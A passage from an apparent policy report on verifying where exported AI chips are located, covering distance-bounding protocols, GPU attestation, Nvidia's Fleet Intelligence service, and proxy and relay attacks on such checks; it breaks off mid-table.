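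2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts its clock. The chip compares this bit with the first bit of its secret string and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The landmark stops its clock, and they repeat the exchange for each remaining bit.
3. The chip reveals the secret string and signs a record of all the bits it received and sent.
4. The landmark checks the signature, the commitment and the replies, and computes the distance bound from the reply times.

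The signature can now take a second or more without affecting the distance bound, because the chip only has to compare two bits during the timed exchange.

A machine near the landmark that doesn't know the secret string has to guess each reply, with a one-in-two chance of being right. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. It could try to get the replies from the distant chip in advance by sending made-up challenges, but those would appear in the record that the chip signs. The commitment prevents someone who controls the signing device from sending random replies before the challenges arrive and then inventing a secret string to fit them.

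Brands and Chaum used single bits because they wanted to measure very short distances, where the time to transmit a longer message matters. A landmark on the internet could send 128 random bits in one packet and receive 128 bits back. An impostor would have practically no chance of guessing the whole reply, and the extra bits would add far less than a hundredth of a millisecond of transmission time. The chip would need a new secret string for each measurement.

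Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published a variant for radio tags in 2005 that needs no signature at the end. The tag and the reader share a secret key, which both use to compute the same two strings of bits before the timing starts. Each challenge bit determines which string the tag takes its next reply from. An attacker can question the tag in advance and learn one of the strings, which raises the chance of a correct reply to three in four, so the protocol needs more rounds.

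An AI chip could similarly set up a temporary key with the landmark, using its attestation key to prove its identity, and then use the temporary key to compute a quick reply. The H100 already sets up temporary keys in confidential-computing mode, but it shares them with the driver on the host, which could compute the reply without the GPU. A location check therefore needs a key that only the chip and the landmark hold.

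Both approaches work only if the chip hides its secret string from the host until the timed exchange is over. If the owner could extract the string early, he could copy it to a computer beside the landmark. That computer would reply in time, and the distant chip would supply a valid signature afterwards. The firmware measurements matter more here than in a simple timed signature, because the checker uses them to confirm that the GPU is running firmware that keeps the string secret.

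### What the chip would need

To run the Brands and Chaum protocol, a GPU would need firmware functions to create and store the secret string, send an unsigned reply to a challenge, and sign the record afterwards. Nvidia's public attestation guides describe a request followed by a signed report, but don't mention a fast unsigned reply.

The GPUs use SPDM, an industry standard for attestation that Nvidia's network cards also follow. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists commands for those cards, including one for a signed challenge, one for measurements, and one that lets the host come back later for an answer the device has not finished preparing. The last is useful when signing is slow, but it doesn't help anyone timing the answer.

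The change would probably not require new hardware. The GPU already has a protected key and security processors, and Nvidia distributes part of the firmware with its driver updates. Avellar and Grunewald also expect delay-based checks to need new or updated software on the chip. Only Nvidia could add the function, since the GPU rejects firmware from anyone else.

How much this would help depends on how quickly the firmware can respond to the host. In Hanoi, even with a connection as fast as Alpay and Alpay's best case of 0.79 ms, the GPU would have just over 0.1 ms to reply.

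The host's CPU might provide a stopgap on existing hardware. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted so that the server's owner cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks a signed statement about this virtual machine together with the GPU's attestation report. Software inside the virtual machine could hold the secret string and send the quick replies. Those replies would locate only the CPU, so the software would also have to show that the GPU was nearby, perhaps by timing an exchange with it. The arrangement would depend on the CPU's protections, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in the Intel and AMD versions.

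### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Before Hopper, Nvidia's Ampere GPUs had only a proof of concept for attestation, according to a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. Attestation became a regular feature with Hopper. For a single GPU in confidential-computing mode, Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same steps and software for Blackwell as for Hopper.

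The two generations differ more in ordinary use. Most of Nvidia's instructions for Hopper assume confidential-computing mode, which can slow the GPU considerably. *EnclaveX* reports a 35% to 63% overhead in text-generation speed on an H200, generally smaller at larger batch sizes. An owner also cannot switch the mode on just for a location check without interrupting work, because the change takes effect only after a GPU reset.

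Nvidia's Corelib library collects signed evidence, including the verifier's random number, outside confidential-computing mode. Blackwell is the only generation on its compatibility list. Nvidia's wider attestation toolkit can also collect evidence outside that mode through its management library, but the toolkit's guide does not list which generations support this.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can monitor GPUs from all three generations, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin.

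| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU can sign an attestation report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On Corelib's list for ordinary mode | No | Yes | No |
| Attestation in Fleet Intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fast unsigned reply for timing | None documented | None documented | None documented |

Fleet Intelligence excludes Hopper chips from attestation, but this is a limit of the service, since an H100 has a device key and can sign reports. Other services, such as Intel's, can attest Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs, in batches of up to eight. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone is not enough to protect a customer's data, but a location check needs only the GPU's identity and a timely answer. A checker could therefore run its own timed attestation on Hopper chips if their owners accepted the drawbacks of confidential-computing mode or Nvidia supported signed reports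 without it.

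## What prototypes and network measurements have shown

No published test appears to have timed a signature from an AI chip and reported how far away the chip could be. Advocates cite demonstrations on real chips but give no results. One paper measured network delay to rented GPUs but did not time signatures from them, and the larger studies timed ordinary computers.

### The demonstrations on H100 chips

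Three sources say the method has worked on Nvidia's H100. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration that used Google Cloud Run for its landmark servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, says working prototypes exist. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. All three may be describing the same prototype.

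None of these sources names the builder or gives the number of chips, their locations or the round-trip times. They don't explain what the chips signed, whether the landmark timed the signature or a separate ping, or whether anyone tried to fool the system. They mention no public code or data either, so for now the demonstrations are only assertions.

Claims that prototypes exist are easy to believe. An H100 can sign a random number and any rented server can time the answer, so a competent engineer with access to one chip could probably build a basic version quickly. A prototype's existence is therefore little evidence that the method is useful. Its usefulness depends on how long the signed answer takes and how much that time varies.

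Cloud Run is a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers in a region the customer chooses. According to Transformer, using such a service for landmarks could save much of the time and money needed to set up dedicated ones. But the checker then has to trust Google about where the landmark is. Google also carries much of its traffic over a private backbone, which the later IAPS design advises landmark operators to avoid because it can add delay. The added delay could make a distance bound too large to be useful near a border, though the bound would still be correct.

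The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. To establish a distance bound that small, a landmark would have to receive an answer within 0.8 ms at fiber speed, or 0.54 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum, including the time for signing. The complete attestation of an H200 server in *EnclaveX* took more than a thousand times as long. A prototype could achieve a 50-mile bound if its signature were extremely fast or if it timed pings without a signature. The figure could also be the typical error of a best guess, which would not prove that a chip is within 50 miles of any particular place.

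Nvidia has demonstrated its own version privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

Both sides of the debate over the bill have drawn conclusions from this limited evidence. In a letter to Congress, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a full review of technical feasibility first, and said the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, saying the groups oppose deployment and then cite its absence as evidence that the method won't work. It also quotes Nvidia as saying software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

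The trade groups are right that a prototype on a few chips is no evidence about a worldwide system. Nvidia or a large cloud company could get that evidence without a worldwide mandate by running the check in many countries, on chips whose locations it already knows, and publishing how many fail. The campaign also claims, on another Center for AI Safety Action Fund page, that the method "can be deployed at scale". It bases this on Nvidia's statement and on security features the chips already have, neither of which provides a false-alarm rate.

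### Rented GPUs in known data centers

The best published figures for actual AI chips come from Alpay and Alpay, who used landmarks to check the locations of rented GPUs. They mainly tested a Blackwell B200 and a V100, a much older Nvidia chip. The B200's host computer didn't answer ordinary pings, so probes from the RIPE Atlas network contacted an open port on it instead.

| | B200 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
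| Probes used in the result | 168 | 167 |
| Reported distance from the claimed site | within 44 km | within 270 km |
| Smallest disc at fiber speed | 79 km | 298 km |
| The same disc at vacuum speed | about 118 km | about 447 km |
| False locations rejected | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The 44 km and 270 km figures seem to be distances between the best estimate and the claimed site. The discs are a better guide to what a checker could prove, and only those calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum are valid for every possible link.

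Even the V100's disc would be small enough for landmarks in much of Asia to rule out China. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur with a connection as good as this one could do so easily, since the nearest Chinese territory is about 1,870 km away. A landmark in Tokyo, about 1,080 km from China, could too. Landmarks in Taipei and Hanoi would be too close to China to rule it out.

These comparisons leave out signing time, however, because the replies came from the host's network software. If the GPU needed 7 ms to sign, about as long as the AMD security processor in *ExclaveFL* took to produce its report, the V100's round trip would rise from about 3 ms to about 10 ms. The vacuum-speed disc would then grow to a radius of about 1,500 km, so the chip would still pass in Kuala Lumpur but fail in Tokyo.

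The tests with false locations were also easier than they sound. In an earlier test with 30 reference machines, the nearest false location listed was Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from the claimed site in Sofia, and the timings alone could not exclude it. Alpay and Alpay rejected it because a Bulgarian company ran the network behind the machine's internet address and the machine's traffic entered the network of Cloudflare, an internet services company, in Sofia. A machine anywhere else would have produced the same evidence if it had used a proxy in Sofia. The discs in the later tests were small enough to exclude much closer places.

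Alpay and Alpay tested false location claims only about machines that behaved normally, so their results show that a false claim fails when nobody interferes with the replies. They did not test whether a cheater could pass by moving a GPU and leaving a proxy at its old address, nor did they try any other attack.

Their work is unusually easy to check because they published their code, data and RIPE Atlas measurement IDs. Anyone can download the original timings and recalculate the discs. A builder of an H100 prototype could publish the same kinds of material.

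### Delays between data centers in Asia

The Japan–China case study in the 2024 IAPS report compared network delays to Osaka from Tokyo and Shanghai. It used data from the network company WonderNetwork on average ping times between ordinary servers, and did not test any chips.

The round trip from Shanghai took about five times as long as the one from the other city. But the case study gives only one average for each city, which isn't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate. IAPS also did not set a time limit in advance.

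The case study shows that ordinary connections can distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai, but it does not show that a GPU in Tokyo would pass a check from Osaka if it had to sign its answer. Even at fiber speed, the landmark in Osaka has to receive the answer within 9.6 ms to rule out China, and the ping alone took 9.33 ms. A 7 ms signature would raise the total to 16.3 ms and the disc's radius to about 1,630 km. The disc would then include Shanghai, so the chip in Tokyo would fail the check.

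Verifying location is even harder in South Korea. Microsoft reported a median round trip of 10 ms between its data-center regions in Seoul and Busan over 30 days in May and June 2024. The cities are only about 325 km apart, but a 10 ms round trip allows a distance of 1,000 km at fiber speed and 1,500 km at vacuum speed. Even a 1,000 km radius around Seoul includes Beijing, Shanghai and all of North Korea, so a chip in Busan would fail the location check.

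Better cables alone wouldn't fix this. China is about 390 km from Seoul across the Yellow Sea, and light in a vacuum could make the round trip in 2.6 ms, so a landmark in Seoul would have to reject slower answers to exclude China. A signal from Seoul to Busan and back takes at least 3.2 ms in a straight fiber, so a chip in Busan connected by fiber would fail the test however quickly it signed. A landmark in Busan could accept answers for about 4 ms and still exclude China. A landmark in Seoul that also had to exclude North Korea, about 38 km away, could accept them for only 0.25 ms.

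These examples show why IAPS guessed that the vacuum-speed rule might cause false alarms for more than half of chips, but they don't confirm that guess, because the rate would depend on where the chips and landmarks are. A landmark in each data-center city would remove many of the false alarms in Japan and South Korea.

A checker might also try to cancel out the network delay. The landmark would time an ordinary ping to the chip's address, then time a signed answer from the same address, and subtract the first time from the second. It would also subtract the normal signing time, which the manufacturer could measure in its laboratory. For an honest chip, the result should be close to zero even if the cable takes a long detour, because the detour adds the same delay to both measurements.

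This would catch a careless cheater. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur answers pings in 2 ms but forwards the signing requests to a GPU in Shenzhen, the extra round trip takes at least 25 ms in fiber and shows up in the subtraction. But the operator can make the computer wait 25 ms before answering pings, which brings the difference to zero. The landmark could compare the pings with those of other machines on the same network, but the operator may control those too.

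The subtraction also depends on a steady signing time. The method could help an investigator decide whether a slow answer comes from a bad connection or a distant chip, but a slow answer still can't prove where the chip is.

### Servers with false locations

The largest early test against dishonest location claims examined commercial proxy servers, which customers rent so that their internet traffic appears to come from another country. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used ping times and network records to check 2,269 servers from seven companies. The companies advertised locations in 222 countries and territories. About a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

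The companies had a financial reason to lie, which makes this test more realistic than one with volunteers. They were like a smuggler who gives a false address and assumes nobody will check it. They had little reason to expect timing measurements, so the test doesn't show how well the method would have worked if they had tried to disguise the delays.

Checking a chip's location is also harder than checking a proxy server's. A proxy company has to respond quickly to customers, so it can't easily avoid giving fast answers that expose a false location. The holder of a smuggled chip can delay its answers. An uncertain result, like those for a third of the proxy servers, would therefore have to count as a failure in a chip check.

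The 2018 study is out of date as a measure of the technique's accuracy. Work since then has used more machines and denser networks of landmarks. The later IAPS design cites tests that located machines to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 computers, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450 landmarks. It also cites a 2024 study by Cho, Weinberg and colleagues on choosing landmarks so that fewer are needed.

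Both results are encouraging for investigators who want a best guess, but they come from regions with good internet connections, while most accounts of chip smuggling concern Southeast Asia. IAPS acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

The measurements by Ye and colleagues in August 2026 were broader and refuted about 6% of the database locations they tested. But wrong database entries are usually mistakes, and the machines' owners took no part in the test. The fitted discs failed more often as vantage points were added, so a larger system will not necessarily produce better results if its checker relies on the wrong kind of limit.

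### Parts, fleets and opponents

Advocates and critics often use "it works" for three different claims. The first is that the parts work, meaning that a chip can prove its identity and a landmark can time its answer. The second is that the system works across a large fleet, with few false alarms and a reasonable response rate wherever customers keep chips. The third is that the system withstands an opponent who controls the servers and the local network.

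| Evidence | The parts work | It works across a fleet | It withstands an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 demonstrations | Asserted, without figures | No evidence | No evidence |
| Alpay and Alpay | Yes for timing, but no timed signature | Too few GPUs | No attack tried |
| Japan–China case study | Shows a usable difference in network delay | No evidence | No evidence |
| Proxy-server study, 2018 | Yes for timing | Thousands of servers, but no AI chips | Caught false claims; no known tampering with delays |
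| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | Yes for timing | Over 100,000 addresses, but no AI chips | No evidence |

There is good evidence for each part separately. *EnclaveX* obtained signed evidence from an H200 a hundred times, and several studies have shown that network delays can limit where a machine could be. Tee and Happel identified GPUs without using keys in small tests. The missing figure is how long a landmark has to wait for a signature from a GPU in another building. One rented chip and one rented server would be enough for a first estimate.

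Testing two GPUs in two data centers reveals almost nothing about a fleet's false-alarm rate. Even if three-quarters of all sites would fail the check, two randomly chosen sites would both pass about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sites would fail, a checker would need to test about 300 randomly chosen sites and have all of them pass. Testing ten thousand chips in one building can't replace this, because those chips share the same cable. The test would also have to run for months to include network faults, changes of internet provider and chips that are switched off for maintenance.

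A test against a separate team trying to defeat the system could be much smaller. The organizers could put a chip in a country where it would be forbidden, register it at a site where it would be allowed, and give the team control of both sites and enough money to lease a fast line between them. They would then count how often the landmarks accepted the chip's false location, and publish the cost of each successful attack and the distance between the two sites.

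## Nvidia's fleet software and what it reports

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already runs on far more AI chips than any published test of location checks has covered, and Nvidia will soon require foreign neoclouds to use it. Nvidia first offered it to data-center operators who wanted to track their own machines and had no reason to deceive it. Most of its weaknesses as a check on diversion stem from that original use.

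### From maintenance tool to export requirement

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and had demonstrated it privately in the preceding months. Reuters, as carried by The Standard, said the software would be an optional update for customers and would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was considering it for Hopper and the older Ampere chips.

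Nvidia's own blog post that month described an opt-in service for tracking power use, temperature, errors and software settings, and did not mention smuggling or measuring location. Nvidia also stated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, a sensitive point because China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* pointed out that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine where a chip was.

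The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" that represent physical or cloud locations, but a zone is only a label that the operator chooses. A second article, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, concluded from these zones that the software could track location.

The service became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia offers it free to owners and operators of its data-center GPUs and to tenants who rent them in the cloud. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN had tried it before then. In its release post, Nvidia again described the service as a way to keep a large fleet healthy and efficient.

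In November 2026 Nvidia began using its fleet software for export compliance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so companies have a strong commercial reason to enroll. Enrollment remained voluntary for everyone else.

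On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. According to the announcement, customers can use the service during BIS audits to confirm which chips they have and where they are. The announcement does not define a neocloud. It also does not mention other foreign owners of AI chips, such as universities or companies that run their own data centers, so the requirement apparently does not apply to them. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that nobody outside Nvidia yet knows when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

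Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

### From the GPU to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence consists mainly of a host agent, which is software on the server that holds the GPUs, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's documentation describes the following path for the data.

1. The operator installs the agent on each server and enrolls it with a token from Nvidia's website. At this point the operator can also give the machine a compute zone and a node group, which are labels for sorting machines. Nvidia's *Usage* lists both as optional.
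2. The agent reads temperatures, power use, errors and other data from the GPU. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows these readings passing through the driver and Nvidia's management software before they reach the agent. The agent also collects data on the server's processor, memory, disks and network.
3. The agent sends health data to Nvidia's cloud every minute and runs an inventory check every hour, according to the default settings in Nvidia's *Configuration*.
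4. Once a day, the agent asks each supported GPU for an attestation report and sends it to an Nvidia verification server. That server checks the report and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator can also request a check at any time, or shorten the interval to as little as five minutes.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, which shows the whole fleet or one compute zone at a time, and can download them as an inventory report.

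The agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU is set up. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the open-source Apache license, so customers can see what it collects before installing it. This helps reassure customers who fear that an American company wants to spy on their work. Publishing the code does little for an auditor, because an operator can alter it as well as read it.

The daily integrity check is the strongest part of the system because it relies on the GPU's own signature. A pass shows that a particular genuine GPU, running firmware that Nvidia recognizes, recently answered a challenge through that server. But the signed report contains no location information, so a GPU would pass in either Johor or Shenzhen.

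### Where the reported location comes from

Each server's entry in the inventory report has a location field with a city, country, region, latitude and longitude. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists these items but doesn't explain how the service determines them. The operator might enter them, or Nvidia might estimate them from the server's internet address or from network delay. The published evidence best supports entry by the operator, but does not settle the question.

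Operators can set a compute zone's city, latitude and longitude with the command-line tool they use to query the service. Nvidia's example for this command uses Baltimore, at latitude 39.0458 and longitude -76.6413. The sample inventory report contains the same city and coordinates. This match suggests that the report repeats whatever the operator entered for the zone, though Nvidia may have just reused a placeholder.

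An address lookup would also be easy, because the report has a separate field for each server's public IP address. But a proxy would defeat it, and the agent has a setting for sending its traffic through one. Many companies need that setting because their servers are behind a firewall.

The Nvidia official described using network delay to Reuters, but none of the later documentation mentions it. The release post, the agent's README and the architecture page describe readings and attestation but no timing step. The inventory report has no field for a round-trip time or a margin of error, and the agent's settings include no landmark servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location in audits.

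This doesn't prove that Nvidia has dropped the idea. Every enrolled machine contacts Nvidia's servers about once a minute, and the servers could time part of that exchange without any special feature in the agent. The agent's code is public, and so is the code of GPUd, the older open-source tool Nvidia built it on, so a programmer could check whether the agent measures delay. But the code would not show what Nvidia's cloud does with the connection.

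Nvidia has not disclosed whether any delay measurement it uses is tied to the chip's signature. Reuters mentioned both confidential computing and timing, but a system can use both and still time only the connection, which would not locate the GPU.

Fleet Intelligence already has most of what it would need to time the signature. The agent stores an address for requesting random numbers from Nvidia's service, and the GPU signs a report containing one. Nvidia could record when it issued the number and when the signed report came back. However, the measured time would include the agent's processing and the GPU's signing, and a delay like the one in *EnclaveX* would make the distance bound useless.

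How precisely Nvidia can locate a chip also depends on the distance to its servers, and the company has not published where they are. A server in California would be roughly 14,000 km from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip would take about 140 ms even through a straight fiber. Light in a vacuum could reach any point on Earth and return in that time, so the delay would not rule out any location. Nvidia would therefore need servers in or near the countries where it wants to check chips.

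The official's comparison with other internet services suggests that the software gives a best guess of a chip's location rather than a bound on its distance. Such a guess is usually good enough to choose a website's language. It might also expose a reseller who shipped chips to China and left the software running with its normal settings, but probably not one who took care to disguise the chips' location.

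### What an auditor would receive

Nvidia can sign an inventory report so that a third party can check it. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the customer downloads a spreadsheet and a digital signature, and an auditor checks both with a free program. A successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since.

Nvidia's service signs the report, not the GPUs, and the signature does not show that the contents are true. If an operator enters Johor as the location of a compute zone and the service copies that into the report, Nvidia will sign it even if the machines are elsewhere. The signature proves to an auditor only that Nvidia's database listed Johor as the location.

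A signed report can also leave machines out, because the customer can limit it to certain compute zones, node groups, tags or dates before downloading it. These filters are useful for reviewing one building, but a customer with 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia and 500 in China could use them to produce a genuine report that covers only the GPUs in Malaysia. An auditor therefore has to start with an independent list of serial numbers for the GPUs the customer bought and check whether any are missing from the report.

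The report records when each machine enrolled in the service and, if it has left, when it left. An auditor who asks for a report covering the right dates can therefore see whether an operator has removed some servers.

How far an auditor can rely on each entry depends on where it comes from.

| Entry in the report | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity result for Blackwell or newer | The GPU's signature, which Nvidia checks | Withhold it, but not forge it without the chip's key |
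| Serial numbers and GPU type | The agent, which reads them through the driver | Change them with an altered agent |
| Compute zone and node group | The operator | Enter anything |
| Public IP address | The server's internet connection | Send the traffic through a proxy elsewhere |
| City, country and coordinates | Not documented | Enter anything, if the service copies the compute zone's location |

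Regular integrity checks could still provide good evidence about location, without measuring distance, if an inspector had seen the chips once. Suppose BIS inspects a set of Blackwell GPUs in Johor, and every one then passes an integrity check every five minutes for a month. Nobody can have shipped them to China during that month, because a GPU in a crate cannot sign anything.

It would work less well with the default interval of a day. Shenzhen is about four hours from Johor by air, and a well-prepared crew might be able to move a few servers and restart them before the next check. Even frequent checks would fail if the operator could collect a month's random numbers in advance and have the GPUs sign them all before they were moved. Nvidia's documentation does not state how long each number remains valid. Honest operators also switch servers off for repairs, so a gap in the record would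 be a reason to visit again, not proof of diversion.

### An agent on the operator's own machine

The operator has full control of the server on which the agent runs, and can stop the agent, remove the machine from the service, turn off the integrity checks or leave out the machine's details. These are normal options in monitoring software, and an operator who uses Fleet Intelligence by choice would expect them. Once the service is compulsory, though, Nvidia needs a rule about how much missing data it will tolerate, and it has not announced one.

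The operator can also alter the agent so that it reports invented temperatures or a false serial number. Nvidia's verification server checks the GPU's firmware, but the documentation describes no check on the agent itself. The operator still could not fake an integrity result for a Blackwell GPU, because only the GPU can produce the signature.

Hopper chips lack this protection because Fleet Intelligence monitors them but does not attest them, so an auditor looking at their record sees only what the operator's server sent. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the service also attests newer GPUs only when confidential-computing mode is off. Neoclouds that run Blackwell chips in that mode for their customers would apparently have the same problem.

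The excluded generations have been a large part of the known smuggling trade. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, studied transactions between 2022 and 2025 and found $13.4 million in Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes toward China. Tom's Hardware lists the models as the A100, the H100 and GPUs based on the AD102 chip, all older than Blackwell. Newer smuggling cases may involve more Blackwell chips, and the share of chips that Fleet Intelligence can attest will grow as data centers replace old equipment. For now, records from Hopper chips would be easy to fake, but a requirement that left Hopper out would miss many of the chips already abroad.

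The agent also can't report on a server where nobody has installed it. A smuggler who bought chips through a shell company will not enroll them, and Fleet Intelligence cannot find them on its own. It can help only by showing that chips are missing from the records of the company that was supposed to have them.

### How much of the fleet it covers

Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs but did not give the total number in use. Several other figures suggest that the share covered is small.

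In its May release post, Nvidia wrote that it had hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. Fleet Intelligence may therefore cover fewer GPUs than a single company's cloud. Large export deals are also of a similar size. In *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Pietsch (2025) reported that the US had approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, or up to 70,000 in total.

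C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, which it denies. If a GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, an illustrative price, that sum would buy about 115,000 GPUs, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide.

The total also includes chips that differ greatly in their importance to export controls. Nvidia has not published how many of the 100,000 are outside the US, belong to neoclouds, or are Hopper chips that the service cannot attest. Most of their owners presumably enrolled by choice, since the first reported requirement dates from November 2026 and applied only to companies seeking partner status. Companies that volunteer for monitoring are probably among the least likely to divert chips, so a clean record for these GPUs would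 be weak evidence about the rest.

Nvidia could make the figure much more useful by publishing the number of attested GPUs in each country and comparing it with the number it has shipped there. It may be reluctant because those figures would also interest competitors and investors, but it could give them to BIS in confidence.

### What Nvidia can do about a missing chip

Nvidia can't use Fleet Intelligence to disable a chip that stops reporting or appears in the wrong country, because the agent only reads data. The company can question the customer, send someone to the site, withhold future chips or report the case to BIS. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures for the new requirement.

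It is also unclear who will monitor the data. The readings go to Nvidia's cloud, but Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The 30 November announcement describes customers verifying their own products for audits. If BIS sees a record only when it requests one, a chip could be missing for months before anyone notices. Automatic reports to Nvidia or BIS would reveal a missing chip sooner, but foreign neoclouds and their governments might object.

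Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the tool to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose that the company's blog post a year earlier had not mentioned. He also said he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone, and called for industry and government to work together. He did not explain in the statement how the tool determines a chip's location or say whether it had ever found a diverted chip.

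## Proxies, relays and manipulated delays

Whoever controls the network around a chip can redirect its messages, delay them or send them over a faster line. A more ambitious opponent could take over a landmark and change its measurements. IAPS examined these attacks in 2024 and concluded that delay-based methods would not always locate a chip correctly if its holder was determined and well equipped. This conclusion mainly concerns finding a chip that could be anywhere. A landmark in permitted territory can show that a chip is outside China with just one signed answer from the chip within the time limit, and most ways of interfering with the network cannot make a chip in Shenzhen answer that quickly.

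### A proxy in Singapore

Suppose an operator registers a GPU in Singapore, moves it to Shenzhen and leaves a proxy at the old address. A message from the landmark across town takes 1 ms to reach the proxy and return. The proxy can't sign the challenge because it doesn't have the device key, so it has to forward the challenge about 2,600 km to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Even over a perfectly straight fiber, that round trip adds 26 ms, so the answer takes at least 27 ms, about twice the 13.2 ms limit for Singapore. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the total would still exceed 18 ms.

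The distance bound also remains correct. A round trip of 27 ms gives 2,700 km at fiber speed and 4,050 km at vacuum speed, and Shenzhen is within both distances of the landmark. The operator can't make the bound too short by moving the proxy, because no route through a third place is shorter than the direct line from the landmark to the chip.

A proxy can still shorten the delay if its connection is more direct than the ordinary internet route. If detours stretched the usual round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen to 50 ms, a proxy with a direct private line could cut it to about 27 ms. The chip would appear closer than before, though never closer than it is. A checker with a limit of 13.2 ms would still reject the chip, but one who had raised the limit to 30 ms to accommodate honest owners with poor connections would accept it.

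All three opponents could set up a proxy, since anyone can rent a small server. According to the later IAPS design, proxies cannot defeat the system because they usually add delay. This is true only if the landmark times a response that contains the chip's signature.

### Timing without a signature

When a landmark times an ordinary ping and collects the signature separately, the proxy can answer the ping itself. The operator needs no special line or stolen key, so a reseller working through a shell company could afford this attack. It is the cheapest of the network attacks and produces the largest error.

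The thesis *Internet Location Verification* (2018) found that an opponent can shorten as well as lengthen the delay measured by common ping tools, because the tools do not protect the integrity of the messages. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), an opponent who can do both can forge a position to within a few tens of kilometers of a chosen place.

Signing every timed reply removes this weakness. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which computers that don't trust one another check each other's locations, and both sides sign each ping. Nobody can sign a reply to a message that hasn't arrived, so the delay an honest landmark measures may be too long but can't be too short. But most participants' keys would presumably be in ordinary software, where an owner could copy them. The method suits an AI chip with a protected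 key better, provided the chip can sign quickly enough.

### Four kinds of relay fraud

Researchers who study distance bounding for payment cards and door passes have names for these tricks. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces the basic idea to a chess puzzle that Conway described in 1976. A player with no particular skill plays two grandmasters by post and forwards each one's moves to the other, so he either wins one game or draws both. In 1987 Desmedt and two colleagues described the same trick against security protocols and called it mafia fraud. An attacker sits between an honest verifier and an honest prover, the party being checked, and passes their messages back and forth. Encryption and signatures do not stop him, because every message is genuine and he doesn't need to understand any of them. But forwarding takes time, which is why researchers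 turned to timing as a defense.

A relay attack on a payment card usually victimizes the card's owner, but with an AI chip the owner is the attacker. The GPU, running Nvidia's firmware, still follows the protocol and correctly answers any challenge that reaches it. The Singapore proxy is therefore a mafia fraud in which the chip is the honest prover and its owner is the man in the middle.

*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, classifies the possible frauds by whether the prover is honest, whether it acts alone and, if not, whether any of the others involved are honest. The four resulting kinds correspond to attacks on a chip check as follows.

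| Older name | Name in Cremers and colleagues | Equivalent for an AI chip | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
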